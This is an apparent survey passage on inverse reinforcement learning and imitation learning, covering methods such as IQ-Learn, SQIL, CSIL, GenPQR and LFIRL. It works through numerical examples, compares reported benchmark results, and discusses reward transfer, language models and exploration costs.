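The entropy bonus makes the optimal policy unique and smooth in the reward, but a long horizon and a low temperature can still make the policy very sensitive to reward changes. Changing each reward by at most Δ changes each action's log-probability by at most 2Δ / (α(1 − γ)). At α = 1 and γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 in the rewards can alter an action's probability by a factor of up to e² ≈ 7.4.

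The entropy bonus does not correct a wrong Q-value, whether the error comes from a stale reward, a poorly fitted network or a lack of data. A higher α makes the policy less sensitive to such errors, but also to correct information.

Orsini and colleagues' results support this distinction. SAC performed about as well as TD3 and D4PG, two off-policy algorithms without an entropy bonus, and all three needed far fewer environment steps than PPO. Their best configuration used SAC, and regularising the classifier still helped on the harder tasks.

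## Methods that avoid the inner loop

When a reward and a policy are trained together, each has to adjust to changes in the other. Several methods avoid this by training a single soft Q-function, which determines both.

### Computing the reward from Q

Finding the soft Q-function for a given reward takes many sweeps over the states, because each state's value depends on the values of later states. The reverse calculation takes one subtraction. The soft Bellman equation rearranges to

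**r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α).**

The table of Q-values also determines the policy, π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). Garg and colleagues call the map from Q to r the inverse soft Bellman operator and prove that it is one-to-one. Any table of Q-values is therefore the optimal soft Q-function of exactly one reward. An algorithm can change Q in any way, and the policy computed from Q will still be soft-optimal for the reward computed from Q.

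In the stay-or-leave example (γ = 0.9, α = 1), the expert again stays 95 per cent of the time. Leaving earns nothing and ends the episode, so Q(leave) = 0. The odds of staying are 19 to 1, so Q(stay) = log 19 = 2.944 and V = log 20 = 2.996. The reward for staying is 2.944 − 0.9 × 2.996 = 0.248. The alternating loops took about eight rounds to get close to this answer.

The shortcut requires the expert's action probabilities in every state and something to fix the overall level of Q, which here was the zero reward for leaving. Demonstrations rarely provide all of this information.

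### IQ-Learn

In the min-max game behind maximum-entropy IRL, the policy player's best reply to a reward is the soft-optimal policy, which is worth V(s₀) from the starting state. Garg and colleagues substitute Q − γE[V(s′)] for the reward, which leaves a problem over Q alone:

maximise over Q: E_expert[ Σ γᵗ ( Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γ V(sₜ₊₁) ) ] − E[V(s₀)] − ψ(Q − γ E[V(s′)]).

The optimization no longer needs a separate policy player because that player's best response is now a formula in Q. Garg and colleagues prove that the new objective is concave in Q for the penalties they study, so gradient ascent on a table of Q-values has no suboptimal local maxima to get stuck in.

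A two-step example shows what this does. In state x the agent can enter y or quit, and in state y it can choose a or b, either of which ends the episode. Let γ = α = 1, and suppose the expert enters 80 per cent of the time and, once in y, chooses a 80 per cent of the time. One table of Q-values that fits is:

| State and action | Q | Probability | V(s′) | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, enter | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.61 | −0.22 |
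| x, quit | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| y, a | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.39 |
| y, b | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Under these rewards, entering has a small negative reward, but the agent usually enters because of what it can do in y. If the algorithm raises Q(y, a) to 2, the probability of a rises to 88 per cent and V(y) to 2.13, but the probability of entering stays at 80 per cent, and the implied reward for entering falls to −0.74. If the algorithm raised the reward for a to 2 instead, the probability of entering would rise to 87 per cent, and computing that change would require an inner loop.

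The expert's average return in the table is 0.71 and V(x) is 1.61, so the objective without the penalty ψ is −0.90, which is the average log-likelihood of the expert's choices. The values of later states always cancel along a trajectory, as they did in the likelihood derivation, so for any dynamics the objective without ψ is α times the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and IQ-Learn without the penalty is behaviour cloning.

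The method learns about the environment only through the penalty, which acts on Q − γE[V(s′)] and so ties each state to the states that follow it. Cloning leaves Q arbitrary in a state that no demonstration visits. If the penalty also covers that state, as it does in the published code, it pushes the implied reward there towards zero. Q then approaches γE[V(s′)], which favours actions that lead to more valuable states. The penalty also fixes the level of Q. In the example, a very weak squared penalty on all four rewards selects 0.19 for entering, −0.19 for quitting, 0.79 for a and −0.60 for b.

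With continuous actions, the sum inside V becomes an integral that usually has no closed form. Garg and colleagues therefore bring back an explicit policy network and alternate between updating Q and taking a soft actor-critic step on the policy. This version has no separate reward network.

With one Humanoid demonstration, IQ-Learn nearly matched the expert in Garg and colleagues' tests, while GAIL and DAC scored less than a tenth as much. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce IQ-Learn's result, and GAIL did far better in their runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The Atari results are easier to interpret because the actions are discrete and the method needs no policy network. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout.

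### Fixed rewards of 1 and 0

Soft Q imitation learning (*SQIL*; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses fixed rewards instead of learning a reward function. It loads the demonstrations into an agent's replay buffer with a reward of 1 for every step, adds the agent's own experience with a reward of 0, and draws half of each training batch from each source. The agent learns from these batches by ordinary soft Q-learning, or by SAC if the actions are continuous.

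If expert and learner both visit a state-action pair, the Q-function fits the average of their labels, d_E/(d_E + d_π). The effective reward for expert behaviour therefore starts near 1 and falls to ½ as the learner comes to match the expert. LS-IQ uses the same kind of least-squares fit with different targets. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping once the training error settles.

The choice of 1 and 0 looks arbitrary, but it follows from adding a penalty to behaviour cloning. Write R for the implied reward Q(s, a) − γV(s′), and let α = 1. On a demonstrated step, the cloning loss plus a squared penalty is

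V(s) − Q(s, a) + λR² = λ( R − 1/(2λ) )² + V(s) − γV(s′) − 1/(4λ).

With λ = ½, the squared term pulls the implied reward towards 1 on demonstration steps. On the learner's own steps, only the penalty applies, pulling the implied reward towards 0. SQIL drops the V(s₀) term, which is the sum of V(s) − γV(s′) along a demonstration. Chen and colleagues, who developed PIRO, therefore treat SQIL and IQ-Learn as regularised versions of the same likelihood problem.

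Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL on four image-based games and three control tasks. In one test, the learner's racing car started at right angles to the track, although in every demonstration it started facing along the track. Overall, SQIL did better than behaviour cloning and about as well as GAIL, even though it doesn't train a reward. But it produces no separate reward to reuse, and it can favour long episodes because its labels are never negative.

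### A reward from a cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, begin with behaviour cloning. They fit a policy π_BC to the demonstrations and define a fixed reward,

r(s, a) = α log( π_BC(a | s) / p(a | s) ),

where p is the uniform policy. They call this reward coherent because the cloned policy is already optimal for it. Coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL) therefore removes the outer loop and runs reinforcement learning once, starting from the clone.

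Reinforcement learning at temperature α would simply return the clone, so CSIL uses a lower temperature β. Suppose the clone takes one of two actions 80 per cent of the time in demonstrated states and chooses evenly everywhere else. At α = 1, the expected reward in a demonstrated state exactly cancels the cost of departing from the uniform policy, so demonstrated and unfamiliar states are both worth zero. At β = 0.5, each step in a demonstrated state is worth

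0.5 log( ½ × 1.6² + ½ × 0.4² ) = 0.154,

because the clone's probabilities are 1.6 and 0.4 times the uniform ones. With γ = 0.9, staying among demonstrated states forever is worth 1.54. An agent that has strayed, and must choose between going back and staying lost, now goes back 94 per cent of the time. The clone would have gone back half the time.

This only works if the clone is close to uniform away from the data. Ordinary policy networks tend to pick extreme actions there, which creates spurious rewards. Watson and colleagues use a final layer that makes the policy return to the uniform distribution in unfamiliar states. They also found that regularising towards the uniform policy during fine-tuning made training diverge, so in practice the KL penalty keeps the learner near the clone.

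Cloning had been a poor starting point for IRL. When Watson and colleagues initialised IQ-Learn from a cloned policy, the policy quickly lost the cloned skill because the Q-function started out random and pushed the policy in random directions. CSIL avoids this problem because its reward is consistent with the cloned policy from the first step.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied CSIL to π0.5, a large pretrained model that maps camera images and instructions to robot actions. They froze π0.5 and trained a small CSIL policy alongside it, and the robot executed the average of the two actions. On a simulated precise insertion task, the success rate rose from 14 to 92 per cent. CSIL gave the largest improvement on four of six simulated tasks and was the only method that never fell below the original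 model's performance. It made little progress on a long assembly task, where the competing methods got worse.

On a real robot that had to push a cube along a marked track, the method became nearly perfect after about 28 minutes of practice. Training π0.5 on the same number of additional expert samples gave a success rate of only about 50 per cent.

The quality of the reward depends on what the clone has learned. When Scherer and colleagues trained the small policy to predict corrections to π0.5 instead of complete actions, the reward distinguished expert from non-expert behaviour less clearly. They also warn that a weak clone slows learning and that the reward will reinforce an expert's bad habits, such as hesitation.

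### Classification, then regression

The calculation for the stay-or-leave example suggests a general recipe for learning from recorded data: estimate the expert's action probabilities, then work out the reward that goes with them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this into a method called GenPQR. The user has to supply a normalisation, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy μ at a known value g(s). With α = 1, the steps are:

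1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action, and take u(s, a) = log π(a | s).
2. Solve Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ] by repeated regression.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

This Q is the value of following the reference policy, not the expert's soft Q-function. The equation in step 2 contains no maximum, so solving it only requires evaluating a fixed policy.

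In the stay-or-leave example, let μ always leave and set g = 0, so that leaving earns nothing. Then Q(leave) = log 0.05 = −2.996 and Q(stay) = log 0.95 − 0.9 × 2.996 = −2.747. The difference is 0.248, as before. If the user instead assumes that the two rewards average zero, the method returns rewards of 0.226 for staying and −0.226 for leaving. Both pairs of rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, so deciding which is right requires outside knowledge.

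Without the inner loop, the main difficulty is estimating log π accurately. The paper's error bound shows that an error in log π can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the reward, or 100 at γ = 0.99, even with ideal coverage of the states. Rare actions are the main danger. If the expert takes an action one time in a thousand and the classifier estimates one in a hundred, log π is off by 2.3 before the error grows in the reward.

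GenPQR's predecessor, DeepPQR, requires one anchor action with a known reward and learns its values only from steps where the expert took that action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. As the number of actions grew to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The simulated environment did have an action with zero reward, so these tests don't measure the effect of a wrong normalisation. Adversarial IRL also supplied the policy estimate in the direct comparison, so the first stage of that pipeline still contained a loop.

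A second dataset can supply the missing normalisation. In a test with 20 actions, the experimenters added 5,000 trajectories that recorded outcomes but not actions, which let them estimate the average reward in each state. The error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action.

### Conservative Q-learning with a loop

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) also learns from recorded data without training a policy, but it still alternates between updating Q and updating the reward. One step fits a soft Q-function to the current reward with conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty that lowers Q for actions missing from the data. The other step fits the reward to Q(s, a) − γV(s′). This step is meant to raise the likelihood of the expert's actions, but it can't use the likelihood's gradient. Park notes that the likelihood depends on the reward only through Q, so its gradient with respect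 to the reward is zero while Q is held fixed.

If Q solved the soft Bellman equation exactly, this target would equal the current reward and nothing would change. All the learning therefore comes from the conservative penalty. For a table of Q-values, with the next states' values held fixed, minimising Park's loss gives

new reward = old reward + c ( 1 − π_Q(a | s) / π_D(a | s) ),

where c is the weight of the penalty, π_Q is the policy implied by Q, and π_D is how often the dataset takes action a in state s. The reward rises for actions that are more common in the data than under π_Q, and the process stops when the two policies agree. If the dataset mixes expert and poor behaviour, the penalty pulls Q towards the mixture.

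This also casts doubt on the convergence theorem, which assumes that every round brings any two rewards closer together. Without the conservative penalty, a round leaves a tabular reward unchanged. In Park's experiments with a single demonstration, SAC policies trained on the learned rewards did better than cloning, DAC and ValueDICE (an earlier method that also works from recorded data) on three of four MuJoCo tasks, while ValueDICE did slightly better on HalfCheetah.

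### LFIRL and diffusion policies

With continuous actions, a classifier can't list the action probabilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use a diffusion policy instead. A diffusion policy learns to turn random noise into expert-like actions by removing the noise in small steps. The direction of each step estimates the score, ∇ log π(a | s), which points towards actions the expert is more likely to take. For a soft-optimal expert and a uniform reference policy,

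∇Q(s, a) = α ∇ log π(a | s),

where the gradients are with respect to the action. V(s) drops out because it doesn't depend on the action. Their method, LFIRL, trains each network once, in three stages.

In its first stage, LFIRL learns the shape of Q by training a Q-network so that its action gradients match the score. It also requires each expert action to have a higher Q-value than slightly altered versions of that action. Suppose the expert's steering angle in some state is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The score is then −4(a − 2), so Q must be −2α(a − 2)² plus an unknown constant. To get V without computing an integral, LFIRL draws actions from the reference policy and minimises the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q − V)/α. The minimum occurs where exp(z) averages one, which is the condition that defines V.

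The second stage of LFIRL sets the level of Q. The unknown constant can differ from state to state, so LFIRL trains another network, b(s), to supply it. It chooses b to keep the implied rewards small across recorded transitions and to make Q zero after an episode ends. It then refits V.

**Stage 3: the reward.** A reward network learns to predict Q(s, a) − γV(s′) by regression, with extreme targets clipped.

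Adding b(s) to Q changes the implied reward by b(s) − γE[b(s′)], which is potential-based shaping. Stage 2 picks the smallest rewards that fit, as a squared penalty does, rather than recovering the expert's true reward levels. Removing b made results worse on every task, even though the demonstrations can't determine b.

The score in stage 1 is also approximate. A diffusion policy learns from noisy actions, and at high noise levels it estimates the score of a blurred distribution. At a noise level where half of the variance scale is noise, the steering distribution in the example would peak at 1.41 instead of 2, and its score would be 40 per cent as steep. The match is exact only as the noise goes to zero, but LFIRL trains one Q-function on all noise levels.

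Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested LFIRL on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), and a robot hand that turns a pen. The baselines included AIRL, ML-IRL, an offline version of ML-IRL, CLARE (another offline method), IQ-Learn, ValueDICE, and two diffusion-based versions of GAIL (DRAIL and DIFO). Every method had the same step budget. In the table below, LFIRL's hours include training the diffusion policy, and the last two columns give the correlation between the learned and true rewards.

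| Task | Fastest baseline, hours | IQ-Learn, hours | LFIRL, hours | LFIRL speed-up over fastest | LFIRL correlation | IQ-Learn correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 (AIRL) | 6.88 | 0.43 | 3.2× | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Medium maze | 2.65 (DRAIL) | 10.10 | 1.07 | 2.5× | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Large maze | 3.05 (DRAIL) | 10.88 | 1.80 | 1.7× | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Kitchen | 3.33 (DRAIL) | 13.72 | 1.87 | 1.8× | 0.67 | 0.34 |
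| Push-T | 1.57 (AIRL) | 8.55 | 0.62 | 2.5× | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Pen | 3.79 (CLARE) | 14.88 | 1.71 | 2.2× | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The speed-up is roughly two- to threefold, and LFIRL had the highest correlation on every task except Push-T, where DIFO reached 0.83. IQ-Learn replaces AIRL's adversarial game with a simpler objective, but it took 1.4 to 5.4 times as long as AIRL on the five tasks with times for both.

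LFIRL produces only a reward, so getting a policy still requires running reinforcement learning once, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues did with SAC to evaluate the maze and kitchen rewards. The method needs recorded transitions from the reference policy as well as the demonstrations, and its results got worse when they used only a half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

### When the dynamics change

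The main objection to these methods is that Q combines the reward with the dynamics of the training environment. Subtracting γE[V(s′)] from Q recovers the reward in principle, but the result is a small difference between two large numbers. If rewards are around 1 and γ is 0.99, Q can be around 100, so a 1 per cent error in Q is as large as the reward.

Computing the reward from Q in a new environment causes a deeper problem. In the earlier example of the driver at the fork, the town is on the left, the quarry is on the right, and the true reward is 1 for being in the town. With γ = 1, Q(left) = 1 and Q(right) = 0, while V is 1 in the town and 0 in the quarry. Roadworks then swap the two roads, so left leads to the quarry and right to the town. Applying Q(s, a) − V(s′) to the new transitions gives left a reward of 1 − 0 = 1 and right a reward of 0 − 1 = −1. Turning right also brings the reward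 of 1 for being in the town, but its total is still 0, compared with 1 for turning left, so the driver ends up at the quarry.

This happens in every environment because the rewards computed this way add up to V(s₀) + α Σ γᵗ log π_old(aₜ | sₜ) along any trajectory, so the best policy for them is always the old policy. IQ-Learn's published method for recovering rewards uses this formula, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics. They report a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on Hopper, measured in the original environment. When Zeng and colleagues used IQ-Learn's reward on the disabled ant, it failed completely.

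Fitting a separate reward network to data from the old environment, as LFIRL and BiCQL-ML do, fixes this error. In the example, the network would give both turns a reward of 0 and the town a reward of 1, and the driver would turn right. Chen and colleagues chose explicit rewards for PIRO because of the problem with changing dynamics. But shaping still leaves an explicit reward ambiguous, so it can contain copied actions unless a restriction, a normalisation or a second environment rules them out.

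Watson and colleagues reply that users often don't need the true reward. Recovering it requires demonstrations from two environments or discount factors, which are rarely available when someone teaches a single robot a task. They consider a shaped reward "a reasonable compromise" if the aim is to stop a cloned policy from drifting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* supports this with a theorem that log π ranks any two policies in the same order and by the same margin as the normalised reward, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same.

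Watson and colleagues also trained agents in a calm grid world, then added random wind to test how well the policies coped. On the grid with a single goal, the expert scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044 and GAIL 0.043, while cloning and IQ-Learn both scored 0.002. On a grid with several goals and varied starting points, IQ-Learn nearly matched CSIL, at 0.104 against 0.107. The experiment shows that a shaped reward can make a policy more robust, but it doesn't test whether the reward transfers, because no agent trained on it again in the wind.

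### Language models

Much of this difficulty disappears for language models because their transitions are deterministic and known. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is that text with the token added. The min-max and likelihood problems therefore coincide for any finite dataset.

If a reward r(x, y) applies to a whole response y to a prompt x, the best policy under a KL penalty also has a closed form:

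π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/α ) / Z(x).

Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum or sample directly from the optimal policy. A method can train a policy to approximate the optimal one, which brings back an inner loop, or it can define the reward as α log(π/π_ref), which makes π optimal for that reward by construction.

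Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, try an explicit and an implicit method. Both start from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behaviour cloning on example responses. The explicit method alternates between training a reward model to score human responses above the language model's own and training the language model on that reward. The implicit method updates only the language model, by comparing human responses with responses from its earlier versions.

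The responses need to come from earlier versions of the model. If they came from the current model, the gradient of log π would average to zero over them, because the probabilities always sum to one, and the expected update would be the same as in SFT.

Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of reward learning using an example with three possible answers, a uniform reference model and a single demonstration. SFT puts all the probability on the demonstrated answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and 3α, reward learning gives that answer 91 per cent and leaves 9 per cent for the other two. As in the two-action example, the cap on the reward keeps the demonstrated answer from taking all the probability.

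In a more realistic test, they trained on only the preferred response from each pair in a dataset of human preferences. On held-out pairs, SFT gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, while both reward-learning methods favoured the preferred one. In experiments with models of one and seven billion parameters, their methods beat SFT in almost every case. In one case, the average score on a public leaderboard rose from 59.47 to 61.03 per cent, a modest gain for a method that has to generate new responses during training.

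Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid generating responses by adapting IQ-Learn. With values measured in units of α, their loss for each token in the demonstrations is

−log π(a | s) + λ ( log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )².

Without the squared term, this is standard next-token training, and the bracket is the implied reward. Both values come from the logits, the scores that a language model turns into token probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't affect the next-token loss. But it raises V at that position by 5, which changes the implied rewards for that token and the one before it. The penalty therefore constrains the overall level of the logits, which next-token training leaves free, and it needs no text beyond the demonstrations.

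Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. On T5, IRL gave small improvements over standard training, most clearly on grade-school mathematics problems. Across their experiments, IRL matched or exceeded standard training on task performance and produced more varied responses. Variety is useful because later training stages often compare several responses to the same prompt. Adding an entropy bonus to standard training was a poor substitute, since it sharply reduced mathematics performance and, at a weight of 0.1, ruined the larger models' summaries. Their GAIL baseline was harder to keep stable. They started it from a model already trained with the standard loss and kept that loss in its objective.

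The two projects used different models and benchmarks, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Wulfmeier and colleagues' approach needs less compute because a language model can process a whole demonstration in parallel but must generate a new response one token at a time. Its reward comes from the language model's own logits, while Li and colleagues' explicit method produces a separate reward model that can score new responses.

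Work on reasoning has kept the inner loop so that the model can learn from its own mistakes, which it cannot do when trained only on demonstrations. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alternates between training a classifier and training a language model, and so has to guard against the language model exploiting the classifier's errors. Training only on demonstrations avoids that risk.

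## Exploration and the cost of environment interaction

An inner loop exposes the learner to its own mistakes, but the learner must then find behaviour that earns the current reward, usually by trial and error. Much of this search is unnecessary because the outer loop picks rewards that favour the expert, so the demonstrations already show behaviour that scores well. A standard inner loop receives only the reward function, however, and starts the search from scratch.

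### How long the search can take

Swamy and colleagues use a tree-shaped environment to prove that the number of environment steps a learner needs can grow exponentially with the horizon T. The agent starts at the root and picks one of |A| branches at each of T steps. Branches never rejoin, so the tree has |A|ᵀ leaves. The expert always takes the leftmost branch, and each reward function in the class gives a reward of 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere. The agent therefore gets no sign of whether it is getting closer until it reaches the rewarded leaf. In the worst case, the learner needs on the order of |A|ᵀ steps to come within 0.5 of the expert's return. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 4²⁰, or about 10¹².

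Behaviour cloning solves the same tree with one demonstration and no interaction, because it only has to copy 20 actions. The reinforcement learner needs exponentially many interactions because it ignores the demonstrations.

The theorem covers inner loops with an entropy bonus. An untrained soft policy picks each branch with equal probability, so it reaches the rewarded leaf in one episode out of 4²⁰ on average. The bonus keeps every action possible at every step, but it doesn't make 20 correct choices in a row likely. It can also outweigh the reward. With α = 1, a leaf with reward 1 has weight e and every other leaf has weight 1, so the soft-optimal policy reaches the rewarded leaf with probability about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The reward has to be about 28 times α before the soft-optimal policy reaches that leaf half the time.

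Small policy steps don't avoid the exploration problem either. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a method like GAIL still has to solve it at least once, even though such a method never fully optimises any single reward.

The tree is a worst case, and locomotion tasks are much easier. A smooth learned reward gives partial credit for moving a little more like the expert, which is why SAC-based methods get close to expert scores on these tasks within a million or two steps. Mazes are more like the tree, since a learner may have to make many correct turns before its behavior resembles the end of a demonstration.

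### Restarting where the expert has been

Demonstrations also show which states a good policy visits. If a simulator can start the learner in any of these states, the search becomes much shorter. Swamy and colleagues use this in moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), which works backwards from the last step, T. It starts the learner in a state the expert visited at step T, tries random actions and chooses a policy for that step. It then does the same at step T − 1, following each random action with the policy already chosen for step T. The reward player picks a new reward at each stage.

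In the tree, four tries at the last step cost 4 environment steps, four tries at the step before cost 8, and so on. The learner finds out that the leftmost branch leads to the expert's payoff after

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840 steps.

The general bound on interactions per iteration is of order

log(|Π||R|/δ) · T³|A|²/ε²,

where |Π| and |R| count the available policies and rewards, ε is the error allowed and δ is the chance of failure. Doubling the horizon multiplies the factor T³ by eight, whereas it squares |A|ᵀ. MMDP needs T iterations and produces a separate policy for each step. Its sibling, no-regret moment matching (NRMM), produces a single policy. NRMM starts at a random point along a demonstration, tries a random action and follows its latest policy to the end of the episode. The bound per iteration is the same, but the number of iterations depends on the problem.

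Starting training at random steps of the episode weakens the guarantee on the final policy. If the training error averages ε, the learner can fall short of the expert by as much as εT² over an episode of T steps. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and a wrong first action sends the learner over a cliff, where it loses one point per step until the end. A learner that makes this mistake 10 per cent of the time loses 10 points per episode on average. But only one training start in a hundred is at the cliff edge, so the average training error is 0.001. The bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10, which equals the actual loss. If training had always started at the first step, the average error would have been 0.1, a hundred times larger.

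Cloning can also lose εT², but MMDP avoids some of cloning's mistakes. In another example from Swamy and colleagues, the agent moves along three rows, and the top two are safe. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step drops down a row 10 per cent of the time, and its later policies go straight. A clone copies the expert's first action and goes straight, so it ends up in the bottom row in one episode out of ten. MMDP tries the first action together with the flawed second step, so it learns to move up first, because a drop from the top row ends in the middle row, which is safe.

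### FILTER

In FILTER, the learner starts each episode in an expert state with some probability, and otherwise starts where episodes normally do. Its loss is at most the smaller of ε̄T² and ε̄_RL T, where ε̄ is the error measured from expert states and ε̄_RL is the error from normal starts. Swamy and colleagues say it is difficult to prove more than this about this mixture of starts.

FILTER was tested on simulated locomotion, with 25 demonstrations per task, and on large mazes that a four-legged ant has to cross. In the locomotion tasks, the environment sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because otherwise behavioral cloning would have matched the expert. The main baseline was a strong adversarial method without restarts, which used a gradient penalty on the classifier and, for locomotion, SAC as the inner loop. FILTER found good policies significantly faster on four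 of the five tasks. Starting half the episodes in expert states worked best for locomotion, and starting all of them there worked best in the mazes. The plots count only the interactions used to train the policy, but both FILTER and the baseline also needed complete trajectories to train the reward.

Ren and colleagues, who include the four researchers who developed FILTER, later disclosed that FILTER's strongest maze results used expert transitions in training as well as restarts. In their tests on the large maze, FILTER with restarts alone scored zero.

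Restarts are easy in most simulators and rarely possible elsewhere. Nobody can place a real robot in mid-air, halfway through a backflip.

### Learners that cannot follow the expert

Expert states are also poor places to practise if the learner can't reach them. A humanoid robot might learn to drop a ball through a hoop when a simulator starts it next to the rim, but the skill is useless if its legs are too weak to jump that high. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, where none of the learner's available policies can copy the expert in every state.

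They first give bad news. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy with a number of interactions that is polynomial in the horizon, even if it can ask how valuable any action would be for the expert. Their positive result depends on how flexible the learner's policies are. Let ε_Π be the improvement that the learner misses at the expert's states because its policy class is limited, under the least favourable reward and current policy. With unlimited demonstrations and n reward updates, the learner then falls short of the expert by at most

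T ε_Π + T² ε + T √(log|R| / n).

More interaction reduces ε, the error of the inner loop, and more reward updates reduce the last term. Only a better policy class or a different set of starting states reduces ε_Π.

The GUITAR algorithm restarts the learner in states from additional data. This data can come from a weaker policy, as long as the learner could reach those states itself. In one test, a barrier blocked the expert's route through an ant maze, so the learner had to find another way. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved this maze. It also learned faster than FILTER in a milder test, where a time limit kept the learner out of the second half. In other tests, the learner's limbs had different lengths from the expert's, so it was physically impossible to restart the learner in the expert's states. There, GUITAR learned faster than a method that used normal starts.

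In all these tests, the additional states came from the best policy available to the learner, which is the policy the algorithm was trying to find. The results therefore show the benefit of ideal restarts. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also note that their condition doesn't capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake, which is what matters near a cliff.

### An inner loop that only has to match the expert

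All these restart methods find the best policy only among those that visit states similar to the chosen starting points. The best policy for the current reward may visit entirely different states. If the reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at a distant one, a learner that restarts along the leftmost path will obtain only 1.

For imitation, that is enough. Ren and colleagues give a short proof. Call the expert's return minus the learner's the gap, and suppose the algorithm produces a sequence of rewards and policies. The true reward belongs to the reward class, so the average gap under it is no larger than the average gap under whichever fixed reward makes the learner look worst. A reward player with low regret has picked rewards that do almost as well as that fixed one. Therefore

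average gap under the true reward ≤ average gap under the chosen rewards + regret of the reward player.

This inequality does not involve the optimal policy for a chosen reward. If the learner does as well as the expert on average over the rewards it faces, the mixture of its policies does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward. Swamy and colleagues had used a version of this argument for algorithms with restarts. An earlier draft of their paper had wrongly concluded that this kind of inner loop would not work.

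The inequality does not specify how the learner matches the expert, so restarting the learner in expert states is only one option. Ren and colleagues instead train the inner loop on a mixture of the expert's transitions and the learner's own. In their model-free method, HyPE, an off-policy algorithm such as SAC uses both kinds of data in every update. Their model-based method, HyPER, fits a dynamics model to both and trains the policy in that model. HyPER can restart the learner in expert states because a learned model can be started from any state.

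HyPE and HyPER both have polynomial guarantees, but HyPE's requires strong assumptions about the environment and the critic, which exclude the general tree. HyPER's guarantee includes a term of 2T² times the square root of the model's error, so HyPER suits tasks whose dynamics are easy to predict.

On MuJoCo locomotion with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, HyPE and HyPER reached expert performance with fewer interactions than cloning-regularised IRL, IQ-Learn, FILTER and an adversarial baseline, and the advantage grew with the difficulty of the task. HyPER ran for 150,000 environment steps and the others for a million. On the large ant maze:

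| Method | Result on the large maze |
|---|---|
| Earlier interactive methods, including FILTER | Zero reward |
| HyPE | Some success, but below behaviour cloning |
| HyPE with restarts in the environment | Above behaviour cloning |
| HyPER, with restarts only in its model | Above behaviour cloning; matched it with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with restarts needed |

Behavioral cloning is a demanding baseline here because it uses no environment interaction. An interactive method must outperform it to justify its environment steps.

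### Expert data in the replay buffer and in the value targets

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) measures two uses of expert data separately. One places expert transitions in SAC's replay buffer, so that half of every batch comes from demonstrations. The current reward function labels these transitions, as it does the learner's own stored transitions. This is nearly the same as the practical version of HyPE.

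The other changes the critic's target. After a transition to s′, SAC normally estimates the value of s′ from an action a′ that the current policy proposes. If the policy is still poor, so is a′, and the critic undervalues states from which the expert did well. On expert transitions, the expert's next action a_E is known, and the modified estimate is a soft maximum of the two:

V(s′) = α log( exp(Q(s′, a_E)/α) + exp(Q(s′, a′)/α) ).

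Suppose α = 1 and the critic assigns a value of 10 to the expert's action and 4 to the policy's. The ordinary target uses 4 plus an entropy term, while the modified one uses 10.002. The critic can therefore learn that the state is valuable before the policy learns to exploit it.

The baseline was maximum-entropy IRL with an unmodified SAC inner loop. The table gives the number of iterations each version needed to reach 70 per cent of expert performance, over five seeds.

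| Task | Unmodified SAC | Expert transitions | Expert transitions and targets | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18× |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.13× |
| Walker | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.36× |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6× |

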